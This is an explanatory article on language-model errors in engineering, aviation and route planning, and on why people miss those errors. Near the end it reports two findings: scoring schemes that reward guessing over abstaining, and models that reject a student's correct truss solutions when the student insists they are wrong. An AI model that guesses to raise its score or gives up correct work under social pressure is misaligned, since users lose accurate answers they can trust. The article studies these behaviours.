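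Gull and colleagues also gave three models the governing equations along with the question. The score of gpt-oss-20b rose from 0.810 to 0.878, partly because it ran out of space less often. The scores of Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 mini barely changed. Both could apparently produce the equations without help, so a formula sheet is unlikely to prevent most of their remaining errors.

Longer solutions go wrong more often. Across the eleven models, each additional milestone raised the odds of a wrong answer by about a fifth. gpt-oss-20b scored zero 6% of the time on problems with one milestone and 25% of the time on problems with six or more. For DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the rate rose from 0% to 3%.

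### Does the wording matter?

A model may answer a textbook question correctly because the question was in its training data. *EngiBench* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested for this by rewriting problems, many from public collections, with a new context and new numbers but the same underlying structure. It compared 16 models, all from 2025 or earlier.

Scores stayed fairly stable on single-step problems. On multi-step problems, accuracy fell for three small models, by 11.4 percentage points for Qwen2.5-7B, 9.3 for GPT-4.1 Nano and 8.3 for Mixtral 8x7B. It fell by only 1.2 points for Google's larger Gemini 2.5 Flash.

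The rewriting changed both words and numbers, so it is unclear which caused these drops. Gull and colleagues reworded 275 of their instances and kept every number, unit and symbol. No model's score changed significantly, and for nine of the eleven models they could rule out a change of more than 0.05 in either direction. The newer models may be more robust, or the new numbers may have caused most of the drops in the older test.

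Zhou and colleagues also wrote a version of each problem that included the necessary engineering knowledge, and another that reduced it to pure mathematics. Qwen2.5-7B gained 16.6 points from the added knowledge and another 15.5 from the mathematical version. Small models therefore seem to have more trouble turning a description into equations than doing the computation. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a stronger model, gained only about 2.5 points from each change.

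### A nickel coating for titanium fasteners

The problems in these tests usually supply the necessary data or use standard values, but in practice engineers also ask models for the data. *LLM Evaluation Based on Aerospace Manufacturing Expertise* (Liu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which an unnamed leading commercial model had to recommend a surface treatment for titanium fasteners in the fuselage of a Boeing 787. The model suggested a 15 to 20 micrometre coating of electroless nickel, which a chemical bath deposits without an electric current.

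The team, most of whom work at the aircraft manufacturer Chengdu Aircraft Industrial, give three reasons why this is wrong. First, they say that the Chinese aviation standard HB 8752-2023 prohibits nickel plating on titanium fasteners because of hydrogen embrittlement, in which hydrogen enters a metal and makes it prone to cracking. The standard instead requires micro-arc oxidation, which grows a ceramic layer on the metal. Second, the model gave no tolerance for the thickness, although they say the quality standard AS9100D requires control to within 5%. The model's suggested range extends about 14% either side of its middle value. Third, they consider the suggested process incompatible with a NASA corrosion standard that limits hydrogen after treatment to 0.5 parts per million.

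The hydrogen objection is the most serious because it concerns whether the fastener could crack. The other evidence is weaker. Liu and colleagues do not explain why a Chinese standard would govern a fastener on a Boeing aircraft. They also calculate a risk of 57,600 failures per flight hour and compare it with a supposed limit of 500. Neither figure makes sense as a failure rate for an airliner, and their case for rejecting the coating would be stronger without this calculation.

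Even if the recommendation is as bad as the team says, a single query shows only that one model gave this answer once, not how often it would do so again or whether a newer model would do the same. Nobody else can repeat the test without the model's name and the exact prompt. The team also chose the example to illustrate a risk, so it can't be used to estimate how common such errors are.

Their larger test gives a better idea of how models of that time performed. It used 2,480 multiple-choice questions on aircraft assembly, aerospace materials and structural steel, in which several options could be correct. A model had to select all the correct options and no others. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with 50.8%, followed by Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 49.4%, while GPT-4o got 44.0%. On the materials questions, which included coatings, the best score was only 42.9%.

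A separate score gave one point for each correct option and took away three for each wrong one. Three models had negative averages on materials, so they would have scored higher by leaving every question blank. The answer key may contain errors, because a Gemini model wrote the questions and answers, and experts reviewed only about 300 from a pool of roughly 7,500. All the models tested are now old.

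### Examination problems and engineering work

*EngTrace* uses exam-style problems because a program must be able to compute the full solution. The questions are in English, contain no drawings or graphs, and don't cover aerospace engineering. Gull and colleagues state that their results do not support using the models in safety-critical systems.

The templates also ensure that each problem makes physical sense. For instance, the queueing problems always keep utilisation below 1, because otherwise the queue would grow without limit. A model loses no marks for applying the standard formula without checking this condition. On a real project, the condition may not hold, and the model would have to recognise that the problem is impossible as stated.

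Zhou and colleagues show how a calculation differs from a design problem with three questions about a drone. The easiest asks how much energy it uses at 200 watts for 30 minutes, which is 360,000 joules. The second asks whether a battery rated at 8,000 milliampere-hours and 11.1 volts can power a 6 km flight at 30 km/h, with 180 watts on the flat second half and 20% more on the uphill first half. Each half takes six minutes, so the drone needs

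216 × 0.1 + 180 × 0.1 = 39.6 watt-hours.

The battery holds 88.8 watt-hours, so the answer is yes.

A delivery drone also has to return, and it could fail to do so even if the model's arithmetic were correct. A return flight at the same power would bring the total to 79.2 watt-hours. The battery could supply that, but not if the designer kept a fifth of the charge in reserve for wind and battery ageing.

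The third question asks for a complete drone system for city deliveries that balances range, payload and cost. There is no single correct answer, so experts decide what a good one should include. *EngiBench* has 43 open-ended tasks of this kind, taken from modelling competitions. Award-winning entries and strong students averaged 8.74 points, while the best models scored about 7 and the small ones less than 4. Models were fairly good at picking out the relevant information but weaker at applying specialist knowledge and dealing with uncertainty. In one case, Meta's Llama 4 received no points for weighing competing goals because it never discussed the trade-offs.

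## What goes wrong when models are used for navigation and flight planning?

For almost every item on a route plan, the pilot of a light aircraft needs both textbook calculations and facts that can change from one week to the next.

| Item | To look up | To work out |
|---|---|---|
| Heading | course on the chart, magnetic variation, wind | compass heading |
| Airspace | boundaries and active hours of restricted areas | whether any leg crosses one |
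| Terrain | heights along the route | a safe altitude |
| Radio | current frequencies | nothing |
| Fuel | winds, fuel burn, required reserve | time and fuel for each leg |
| Performance | aircraft handbook, runway length, temperature | take-off and landing distances |

Mistakes in the middle column are data errors, such as an outdated frequency, while mistakes in the last column are calculation errors. A current chart can correct only the data errors, and repeating the calculation can correct only the calculation errors.

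The facts also go out of date at different speeds. The US government reissues its visual flight charts every 56 days, while a notice that closes a runway can take effect within hours. A model's training ends months before most people use it, so it can account for such changes only if it looks them up or the user supplies them.

### A flight from Maryland to Arizona

Cade Halle, who manages the flying clubs programme of the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), asked ChatGPT to plan a real trip in a Cessna 182, a small single-engine aircraft, from Frederick, Maryland, to Buckeye, Arizona. The plan had to account for fuel burn, terrain, airspace, weather, official notices and fuel prices. Halle, who describes the exercise in AOPA's *AI in Flight* (July 2025), also planned the flight by hand.

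ChatGPT allowed for the winds when it calculated fuel burn, and Halle found it strikingly accurate on how far he could safely fly on each leg. But it made mistakes with information he considered easier. It gave wrong radio frequencies for several of the stops, and its route went through several restricted areas in southern New Mexico. A restricted area is airspace that contains a hazard, often military firing, and a pilot needs permission to enter it while it is active.

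At one stop, ChatGPT gave a navigation frequency as the common traffic advisory frequency, which pilots use to tell each other where they are at an airport without a working control tower. Most radio beacons for aircraft navigation transmit between 108 and 118 megahertz, and civil pilots normally talk above 118, so the pilot would probably discover this mistake when trying to tune the radio. A wrong frequency inside the voice band would be harder to notice, because a pilot who announced the approach and heard nobody might conclude that the airport was quiet.

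Halle thinks an experienced pilot would easily recognise the pitfalls of planning this way, but he worries about students. He says the errors could easily have gone unnoticed if he hadn't made his own plan.

This was one trial, and Halle doesn't give the model version or the exact prompt, or say whether ChatGPT searched the web. The wrong frequencies could have been out of date, copied from other airports or invented.

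### What models remember about aviation

Brooker and Hughes (2026) tested models' aviation knowledge more systematically in *Pre-Flight*, giving 44 models 300 multiple-choice questions, mostly on airport ground operations and on international and US regulations. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, answered 82.7% correctly. Aviation professionals scored about 95% in a conference quiz, but so few took part that the size of the gap is uncertain.

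The models did worst on US regulations, getting an average of 53% of those questions wrong, compared with about 23% for ground operations and for the rules of the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency that sets worldwide standards. When Brooker and Hughes checked questions that nearly every model missed, they found that two of their own answers were wrong. They corrected both but suspect a few others are wrong too, so the 53% is probably a little too high.

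Brooker and Hughes suggest that international material appears more often in training data because it is more widely published. If so, small airports' frequencies should be even harder for models to get right, since they appear in few documents and can change. But the test had no questions about such frequencies, and Brooker and Hughes intend it only for uses that are not safety-critical.

### Routes around no-fly zones

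ChatGPT may have drawn the route through restricted areas in New Mexico because it lacked data on their boundaries, or it may have had the data and miscalculated the route.

In *End-to-End LLM Flight Planning with RAG-based Memory and Multi-modal Coach Agent*, Tabrizian, Aziz and colleagues (2026) removed the first possibility by supplying the boundaries. They gave four models an origin and destination around Dallas–Fort Worth, the limits of the permitted airspace, and two, four or seven no-fly zones, all as text. Each model had to return a list of waypoints, the points at which the aircraft changes direction. A route counted as valid only if it connected the given origin and destination, kept its waypoints inside the permitted airspace and crossed no no-fly zone.

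| Model | Valid routes, model alone | Valid routes, full system |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 83.6% | 93.8% |
| o4-mini | 84.4% | 90.7% |
| o3-mini | 79.6% | 88.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 37.3% | 55.6% |

Even with the right data, the models working alone produced an invalid route at least 15% of the time. One difficulty is that a list of waypoints can look safe when the line between them isn't. Suppose a leg runs from (0, 0) to (10, 6), in kilometres east and north, and a no-fly zone covers everything from 4 to 6 km east and from 3 to 5 km north. Both waypoints are well outside the zone, but the aircraft flies 0.6 km north for every kilometre east, so it enters the zone at (5, 3) and leaves at (6, 3.6), after more than a kilometre inside. This is obvious on a map, but finding it from a list of coordinates takes a calculation.

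GPT-5.4, the newest of the four models, did by far the worst. Tabrizian and colleagues attribute this to weaker instruction-following when the geometry is tight. They call the other three "reasoning models", so GPT-5.4 may have answered without working through the problem first, as its smaller version does by default.

The full system shows the model earlier valid routes and adds a checker, which tests the new route with geometric tools and uses o4-mini to inspect a drawing of it. The earlier routes have the same start, finish and zones as the new one, so the improvement may be smaller on a problem with no earlier routes to show. The earlier routes didn't help o3-mini until the researchers added the checker.

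The geometric test that counts the remaining invalid routes can also block them, so they needn't be dangerous. A*, a standard search algorithm, avoids the problem by searching only for routes that keep out of the zones. Its routes averaged 190 km, while the models' valid routes averaged between 192 and 197 km when the models worked alone. But the models kept further from the zones and used about four waypoints instead of 18. They can also accept a request in plain language, such as to stay well clear of hazards, but A* can follow such a request only after someone has turned it into a formula.

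### A heading with the wrong sign

Even a good route can lead the wrong way if the pilot steers the wrong heading. Charts show directions from true north, but a compass points to magnetic north. The angle between the two is the magnetic variation, and it differs from place to place. Where the variation is east, the pilot subtracts it. For a true course of 090° (due east) and a variation of 10° east,

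magnetic course = 090° − 10° = 080°.

If a model adds the variation instead, it gets 100°. A pilot who steers 100° by the compass is actually flying 110° from true north, so the error is 20°, twice the variation. Ignoring wind, after 60 nautical miles the aircraft is

60 × sin 20° ≈ 20.5 nautical miles

to the side of its track. A light aircraft at 120 knots covers that distance in half an hour.

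The wrong answer is plausible because both headings are 10° from the true course, so someone who checks only the size of the correction will accept either. The wrong answer also uses correct data. If the pilot had subtracted correctly but used an old variation that was 1° out, the aircraft would be only about one mile off track at the same point.

On Halle's flight, for example, the variation is roughly 10° west in Maryland and 10° east in Arizona, so the pilot has to add it at the start and subtract it at the end. A model that kept adding the variation on the later legs would get every heading near Arizona wrong by about 20°.

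Models may make this mistake only rarely. Sign errors were uncommon among the wrong answers that experts classified for *EngTrace*, although that test didn't include navigation.

Other wrong headings are much easier to catch. *FLY-EVAL++* (2026), which tests models on predicting an aircraft's next position, speed and direction, includes a reply from a small DeepSeek model in which the predicted track reverses from 0° to 180° in one second. The same reply gives a turn rate of 0.5. If the unit is degrees per second, the turn should have taken six minutes. A simple program could reject this reply by comparing its numbers.

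### At sea and in orbit

A sign error can matter just as much when two ships meet. The international collision regulations say that when two power-driven ships are crossing, the one with the other on its starboard (right) side must keep out of the way. Suppose a ship heading 350° sees another at a bearing of 020°, heading west. The compass passes through 360° between 350° and 020°, so the other ship is 30° to starboard and the first ship must give way. But simple subtraction gives 020 − 350 = −330, and anyone who took the minus sign to mean "to the left" would decide that the other ship had to move. Both ships would then keep their course and speed, though the rules require only the other ship to do so.

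There seem to be few or no independent tests of general models on such encounters. *Navigation-GPT* (2025) describes a language model trained specifically for ship navigation and reports that it gave reliable advice on the collision rules in the paper's own scenarios. This is little evidence of what a general chatbot would advise.

Passage planning, the marine equivalent of flight planning, also seems to lack a good test. *LLM-VLM Fusion Framework for Autonomous Maritime Port Inspection* (2026) tested older models on planning simulated port inspections by a drone and an uncrewed boat. All of them did fairly well when one vehicle only had to follow waypoints or watch an area. A real passage plan also has to account for the tide when comparing the ship's draught with the depth of water at its arrival time.

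*Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?* (2026) tested models on orbital mechanics, using a problem from an international competition in planning spacecraft trajectories. The models' average score for strategy rose from 9.3 to 21.15 out of 26 in about two years. However, they consistently failed to turn their strategies into working solutions because of simple mistakes, such as syntax errors in their programs and mixed-up units.

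Some of these unit errors would be obvious to an engineer. For example, a satellite in a circular orbit 7,000 km from the Earth's centre has a speed of

√(398,600 / 7,000) ≈ 7.5 km/s,

where 398,600 is the Earth's gravitational constant in kilometres and seconds. With the radius in metres, the same formula gives 0.24 km/s, about the speed of an airliner. But if a program passes this speed straight to its next step, nobody may see it.

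In *Taramandal-GPT*, Sharma, Gupta and Abidi (2026) report competitive results for a specialised model on 299 astrodynamics questions, scored on both numerical accuracy and similarity of meaning. An answer with the right explanation and the wrong number could score well on similarity, so only the numerical score is much use to someone planning a manoeuvre.

### Two mountain rescues

People also ask chatbots for hiking routes. On 4 July 2026, two Lithuanian hikers in Poland's Tatra mountains wanted a shortcut to the Valley of the Five Polish Lakes. ChatGPT directed them to a ledge called Świnicka Ławka, according to a notice from the mountain rescue service TOPR reprinted in naTemat's *Zapytali AI o skrót w Tatrach. Musiał lecieć po nich śmigłowiec*. They got stuck in climbing terrain below the peak Niebieska Turnia, and a helicopter rescued them unhurt.

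The ledge is real, and climbers use it to cross the north face of Świnica and to leave their rock routes, according to Мой ГОРОД's *Туристы доверились ChatGPT и потерялись в горах*. The article suggests that ChatGPT combined hiking and climbing sources, some of which call the ledge easy, meaning easy for a climber with equipment. If this guess is right, the mistake is of the same type as using a valid formula in the wrong place. Checking a map would confirm that the ledge exists, which might make the advice seem more reliable. An invented place is easier to rule out, such as the "Sacred Canyon of Humantay" in Peru, which Digital Trends says chatbots made up as a destination.

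ChatGPT's part in the rescue is fairly well supported, but all the evidence has the same origin. RMF24's *Dwoje turystów utknęło w Tatrach. Przewodniczką była... sztuczna inteligencja* attributes the same account to TOPR's duty rescuer, who presumably heard it from the hikers. Nobody quotes the hikers' question, so it isn't clear whether they asked for a walking route or just the shortest one. It is also unclear from TOPR's notice whether they got stuck on the ledge or after missing it.

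Мой ГОРОД adds that when journalists later asked the chatbot to assess its advice, it agreed that it shouldn't have recommended that route. This is weak evidence, since chatbots often agree when a user suggests they were wrong.

The second rescue took place on Mount Shasta in California at the end of August 2026. Three novices left their base camp at 3 a.m. on a Sunday and reached the summit at 7 p.m., seven hours after the recommended turnaround time. They lost the route in the dark, one of them injured a knee, and they spent the night in a canyon. According to a sheriff's office statement carried by CBS News' *Hikers rescued from California's Mount Shasta*, the hikers had relied heavily on Google's Gemini for the route and packing, and it had recommended far less food and water than they needed.

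It is unclear from the statement whether Gemini got the quantities wrong. According to the US Forest Service's account in FOX Weather's *Novice climbers rescued after AI-planned Mount Shasta ascent goes sideways*, the group set out with enough food and water for an eight-hour climb. If the hikers told Gemini to plan for eight hours, its quantities may have been about right for that time but too small for the actual climb. If Gemini supplied the eight-hour estimate, its mistake was the time, and the shortage followed from that.

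Either way, the hikers had other chances to notice that something was wrong. By 1 p.m., after ten hours of climbing, they had reached 11,000 feet, less than halfway from their camp at 8,400 feet to the summit at 14,179 feet. They discussed turning back but went on. Two hours later, one group of climbers advised them to turn round and another encouraged them to continue. The phone they were using to navigate died on the way down. They had also planned the trip with YouTube and a smartphone app, so not all of their information came from Gemini.

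In Jefferson Public Radio's *Mount Shasta hikers relied on AI. Their trip ended in a rescue* (2026), lead climbing ranger Nick Meyers says that Gemini wasn't wholly to blame, since the information "wasn't terrible" and the three hikers made bad decisions. He had seen two other incidents involving AI that year, neither of which needed a rescue. One visitor carried a very bad AI-generated map, and another camped in a prohibited area because she relied on a ChatGPT answer that it was allowed.

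These accounts come from rescuers and journalists. An accident investigator, such as the US National Transportation Safety Board, would need the conversation to judge what part a chatbot played. An aircraft on a wrong heading leaves the same track whether the pilot or a model calculated the heading, so if nobody saves or mentions the conversation, investigators may record only a navigation error. Counting the accident reports that name a chatbot could therefore understate the problem. In AOPA's article, Halle reminds pilots that an accident report will still name them, not ChatGPT, as the pilot in command.

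### Two drives on Mars

NASA has used a language model to plan a route under much tighter control. Its Perseverance rover drove 210 metres on Mars on 8 December 2025 and 246 metres on 10 December, following waypoints generated by Anthropic's Claude. Radio signals take too long to reach Mars for anyone to steer the rover in real time, so human planners normally study the terrain, place waypoints no more than about 100 metres apart and send the whole plan in advance.

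NASA JPL, which operates the rover, describes how the drive was planned in *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026). Engineers gave the model the same images and data that human planners use, including high-resolution orbital images and measurements of the ground's slope. The model identified features such as boulder fields and sand ripples, then produced a continuous path with waypoints. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* says that Claude also wrote the commands for the drive.

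Before sending the commands, the engineers ran them through a "digital twin", a virtual replica of the rover, and checked more than 500,000 telemetry variables, the readings that a rover reports about its own state. The stated purpose was to make sure the instructions were fully compatible with the rover's flight software. Compatibility alone does not make a route safe, since a valid command can still send the rover towards a boulder too small to see from orbit.

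The rover provided some protection against that, because its own navigation system chose at least some of the path between waypoints. An animation of the second drive shows the rover evaluating several possible paths as it moved, and NASA's map shows the planned and actual routes as separate lines.

Halle had much less help with his flight. He supplied no charts, as far as his article shows, and his own plan was the only check. A mistake could also have killed him, while the worst outcome on Mars was losing a very expensive rover.

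NASA JPL doesn't say whether the engineers rejected or changed any of the model's waypoints before the drives, so the success can't be credited to the model alone. Two drives are also too few to estimate how often the model's routes would fail.

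## Why do wrong answers look right, and why do people miss them?

Halle caught ChatGPT's mistakes by comparing its plan with his own. A wrong radio frequency usually has the same format as a right one, so he would probably have missed some of the mistakes if he had only read the plan carefully. Such mistakes look right and go unnoticed partly because of how developers train and score models, and partly because of how people read the answers.

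### Learning the form without the fact

Models learn to predict text during pretraining, the first stage of training. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) explain why this teaches correct form much more reliably than correct facts. Spelling follows recurring patterns, so models learn it well. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* notes that large models rarely misspell words after pretraining.

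A person's birthday follows no pattern. If the date isn't in the training text, the model can still complete "was born on" with a well-formed date, because that text contains many other dates in the same position. The same presumably goes for the yield strength of an obscure alloy. The model can learn the usual unit, number of digits and range from other alloys, and an engineer would use the same features to judge whether the figure was reasonable.

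Kalai and colleagues make this exact by comparing writing with an easier task, judging. Suppose someone uses the model to sort a mixture of statements, half of them valid and half of them errors, by accepting each statement to which the model gives a high enough probability. Leaving out two correction terms that are usually small,

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in judging.

For example, a model that has never seen someone's birthday might give all 365 dates the same probability. No probability cut-off can then separate the right date from the wrong ones, so the model misjudges half of the mixture. Doubling that 50% gives an error rate of 100%, close to the actual rate of 99.7% (364 in 365) for a model that names a date at random.

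The result holds even if the training text contains no errors, so cleaner data would not fully solve the problem. But the result describes models right after pretraining, and later training removes many of their errors, so the formula can't predict how often a current model will be wrong.

### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and colleagues also estimate which facts a model is likely to get wrong. In a simplified setting, a model's error rate on a type of fact is at least roughly the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. It should rarely get a country's capital wrong, because every capital appears many times.

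The reasoning comes from Alan Turing's method for estimating what a sample has missed. If many items appear only once in a sample, many others probably don't appear at all. Kalai and colleagues report that later experiments largely support the link.

Much engineering data is more like people's birthdays than capital cities, because it appears in few documents. The rated load of a particular bracket, for example, may appear in only one or two. Rarity may also be why models did badly on US regulations in Brooker and Hughes's aviation test.

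Rarity can't be the whole explanation. Kalai and colleagues point out that most publications appear in several places, yet models are known for inventing references. *Role of Uncertainty Quantification in the Explainability of Large Language Models* (Lybeck, Yadav and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Idaho National Laboratory, a US Department of Energy lab. The researchers asked the lab's assistant, built on GPT-4o, for the top five publications on "micro reactors". It listed four books and suggested some journals. It named the wrong editor for one book, and another does not appear to exist.

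All four titles on the list concern small reactors for chemical processes, but the question came from a nuclear laboratory and probably meant small nuclear power plants. Lybeck and colleagues don't mention this possible mismatch, which would be a larger problem than the faults they describe.

### An early choice carried through

A wrong choice of method can spread to the conclusion, like the wrong intermediate step Sato warns about. In *VArsity*, Talkington and Molzahn (2025) describe a power engineering problem on which OpenAI's ChatGPT o1 made a poor choice near the start and then did most of the arithmetic correctly.

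The problem involves reactive power, which flows back and forth between a source and a load without doing useful work. A load uses 50 watts of useful power, while its reactive power varies between −36 and +60 VAr (the unit of reactive power). The designer can add an inductor, which is always connected and adds a fixed amount of reactive power, and a capacitor, which a switch connects when needed and which subtracts a fixed amount. The electricity company charges according to the worst power factor,

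power factor = P / √(P² + Q²),

where P is the useful power and Q is the reactive power left for the source to handle. The best design therefore keeps the largest Q as small as possible.

ChatGPT o1 sized the parts so that Q would be zero at both ends of the load's range, and called this "a common approach". Moving both zeros inwards is better, because Q is small on both sides of each zero, and placing them at the ends wastes half of that benefit on loads that never occur.

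| | o1's design | Best design |
|---|---|---|
| Load values at which Q is zero | −36 and 60 VAr | −12 and 36 VAr |
| Inductor | 277.8 ohms | 833.3 ohms |
| Capacitor | 104.2 ohms | 208.3 ohms |
| Largest Q | 48 VAr | 24 VAr |
| Worst power factor | 0.72 | 0.90 |

Someone who checked o1's division, 10,000 / 36 = 277.8, would find it correct. They could also confirm that Q is zero at both ends, as o1 stated. o1 also wrote that nobody could do better with these parts. The reply contained one numerical mistake. It gave limits of 60 or 96 VAr for Q, which never exceeds 48 VAr in o1's own design.

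This one case shows how an early error can spread, but not how often that happens. *EngTrace* found that longer solutions fail more often, which is consistent with early errors spreading. But longer solutions also have more places for unrelated errors, so the finding doesn't prove that early errors are the cause.

### Scores that reward a guess

A model could avoid many wrong answers by declining to answer, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual scoring discourages this. Most tests give one point for a right answer and zero for a wrong answer or an abstention, so even a guess with a small chance of being right raises the expected score. *EngTrace* also gives zero for wrong and missing answers.

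A penalty changes the calculation. If a wrong answer costs L points and the model has probability p of being right, a guess earns on average

p − (1 − p) × L,

which is positive only when p is greater than L / (1 + L). With a penalty of 1, the model should answer only if it is more than 50% likely to be right. With a penalty of 3 the threshold is 75%, and with a penalty of 99 it is 99%. Kalai and colleagues note that the right penalty depends on the use, since an invented lift capacity does more harm than an invented acronym.

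Researchers looked at ten widely used tests and found that only one gave any credit for admitting uncertainty, and that credit was minimal. They also compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to make its best guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

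On accuracy alone, o4-mini scores higher than GPT-5-mini, but it gives nearly four times as many wrong answers. If the scoring deducted even a tenth of a point for each wrong answer, GPT-5-mini would score higher. The last row shows the results when the prompt promised credit only for correct answers. GPT-5-mini's share of right answers rose by 5.8 percentage points and its share of wrong answers by 55.9, so fewer than one in ten of its extra guesses were right.

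Kalai and colleagues then tried a simple way to reduce errors in four leading 2025 models. Each model answered each question twice, compared its two answers, and abstained if they disagreed. The table gives the average score per question.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Score with penalty of 1 before | Score with penalty of 1 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
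| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the change for all four models. This is good evidence that the incentive exists. Three of the four researchers work or have worked at OpenAI, so they probably know how developers use such scores. But they don't measure the effect on any particular model's training, so their results don't show how much of the guessing in current models comes from this incentive.

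### Does it help to ask how sure the model is?

A plausible error would do less harm if the answer came with a warning that it might be wrong. Lybeck and colleagues explored this with three questions about nuclear plants. They asked each question in three wordings, all in one conversation, so earlier answers may have influenced later ones.

They asked the assistant how confident it was only once, after a question about trash racks, the screens that keep debris out of a plant's cooling water. It said it was highly confident, and its answer was right. The exchange doesn't show whether it would have been less confident in a wrong answer.

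Another question was about the Young's modulus, a measure of stiffness, of the nickel alloy Inconel 690. The assistant gave 211, 207 and 208 gigapascals. All three are reasonable at room temperature, but the value falls to 125.5 at 2,000°F (about 1,090°C). An engineer who used 211 for a part at that temperature would expect it to bend about 40% less than it does.

None of the three answers mentioned temperature, though one advised checking a data sheet. The assistant named temperature only when the researchers asked what mattered most in determining the value. A user who didn't already suspect that something was missing might never ask that question.

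Lybeck and colleagues also measured the answers' similarity with a score based on shared words. The two bare answers, 211 and 208, were 95% similar. The answer that recommended a data sheet was only 63% to 65% similar to the others, so the most careful answer looked like the outlier.

The last question was how stress affects the time control-room operators take to act. All three answers stated that stress slows operators down, but none mentioned that it can also speed them up and cause more mistakes. Asking again can show that an answer is unstable, but it won't reveal an omission the model makes every time.

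Kalai and colleagues provide a better test of confidence, although they used trivia questions. They told the same four models that abstaining would earn 75% of the credit for a right answer, so answering was worthwhile only if the chance of being right was above 75%. Without the two-answer check, fewer than 75% of the answers each model gave were right, so all four would have scored higher by abstaining every time. The models were also overconfident when the threshold was 90%.

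A model's internal probabilities carry some useful information about whether its answer is right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared these probabilities for right and wrong answers from three older models. For a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, the right one had the higher probability about 75% to 78% of the time, against 50% for chance. But chatbot users normally see only the text, without these probabilities.

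### A rating based on aerospace practice

An aerospace engineer with twenty years in the industry has proposed that language models give users a fuller confidence rating with each answer. Aerospace engineers know the range of speeds and angles over which wind-tunnel data support an aerodynamic model, and they treat results outside that range with more caution. The proposed rating would multiply three scores: how well the training data cover the subject, how close the question is to known cases, and how stable the answer is when the wording or the data change.

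One example asks whether a person's symptoms mean that they have Lyme disease. The subject is well covered (95%), but the particular symptoms are far from known cases (25%) and could fit several diseases (50%):

0.95 × 0.25 × 0.50 ≈ 12%.

Another example asks for the minimum wire gauge for a 20-amp circuit, which scores 95% on all three:

0.95³ ≈ 86%.

The engineer warns that the scores are only illustrative and that multiplying them isn't rigorous because the factors are not independent. This could make a large difference. If the three doubts overlapped completely, the overall confidence would equal the lowest score, 25% for the symptoms and 95% for the wire. The engineer also expects that distance from the training data would be hard to measure, companies might not want to disclose the data, and running every question several times would be expensive.

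An answer could get a high rating and still leave something out, as the Inconel answers did. The right wire gauge depends on whether the wire is copper or aluminium, which the question doesn't state. ChatGPT's answer of 4/5 of a plane might also have got a high rating, because it came from a standard formula in a well-covered subject.

### Longer explanations and more trust

Without such a rating, users have to judge an answer from its text. Steyvers and colleagues tested how well 301 people in the United States could do this, most of whom had no special knowledge of the topics. Each participant read a model's answers to 40 questions and estimated the chance that each answer was right.

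Participants who read the models' ordinary explanations were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. For a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, they rated the right one as more likely to be correct about 59% to 60% of the time. On the multiple-choice questions, they also tended to overestimate the models' accuracy.

Other participants read explanations that varied in length and in how certain the wording was. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at spotting errors. They rated the right answer higher 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% of the time with no explanation, a difference small enough to be due to chance. A long derivation may therefore reassure an engineer without giving them good reason to trust the result.

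Participants' confidence fell when an explanation began with words such as "I am not sure". When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the cases in which the wording matched the model's internal probability, participants were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but their own answers were no more accurate.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output with less scrutiny than the evidence warrants. Participants chose the model's answer to 82% of the multiple-choice questions, but this is not necessarily automation bias, because people who know less than the model may be sensible to follow it. When participants chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

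A 2023 experiment with consultants at Boston Consulting Group gives clearer evidence. The researchers chose a task that GPT-4 was likely to get wrong. Consultants who used GPT-4 were less likely to reach the right answer than those who worked without it. The group without GPT-4 showed that consultants could solve the problem themselves.

Neither experiment involved engineering calculations or current models. Steyvers and colleagues also chose many difficult questions, on which the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time, and did not let participants look up the trivia answers. An engineer with relevant training and a handbook should do better.

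### Students who looked for the errors

Many engineering students believe they can spot such errors. In a survey at the end of a 2026 Boston University course on statics, the study of forces in structures at rest, 84.2% of respondents agreed that they could judge whether an AI-generated solution to a mechanics problem was correct (Apostolakis, Jahedazad and colleagues, 2026, *TrussTutor-Bench*). The survey did not test their ability to do so.

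In an exam at Georgia Tech in spring 2025, Talkington and Molzahn asked 30 students to find, explain and correct the errors in o1's circuit design. The three errors were the poor choice at the start, the wrong limits for Q, and the claim that nobody could do better. Eleven students found all three, 12 found one or two, and seven found none. The students had good reason to look hard, since they knew the solution was wrong and were earning marks for finding out why.

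One student solved the problem before reading o1's solution, got the same wrong answer, and then didn't know how to proceed. Solving a problem again is normally a good check, but it failed here because the student made the same mistake as the model. This could happen to other students too, since *Structured AI Demonstrations and Student LLM Use in Engineering Mechanics* (2026) lists solving the problem again among the ways students report checking AI answers.

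In autumn 2023, most students on the same Georgia Tech course had found the errors in GPT-4's solutions to related problems. The comparison is rough because the problems were different, but it suggests that a better model's errors can be harder to find. Better models also make fewer errors, and Talkington and Molzahn report that o1's successor, o3, did far better on all the problems.

A reader who doubts an answer may also ask a model about it. Apostolakis and colleagues gave 13 models correct student solutions for trusses, which are frames made of straight bars. Each came with a message in which the student insisted the work was wrong and claimed that friends, the professor and the answer key all disagreed with it. Even on problems they had solved correctly, the models rejected the student's correct work in 1.6% to 50.0% of cases, depending on the model.

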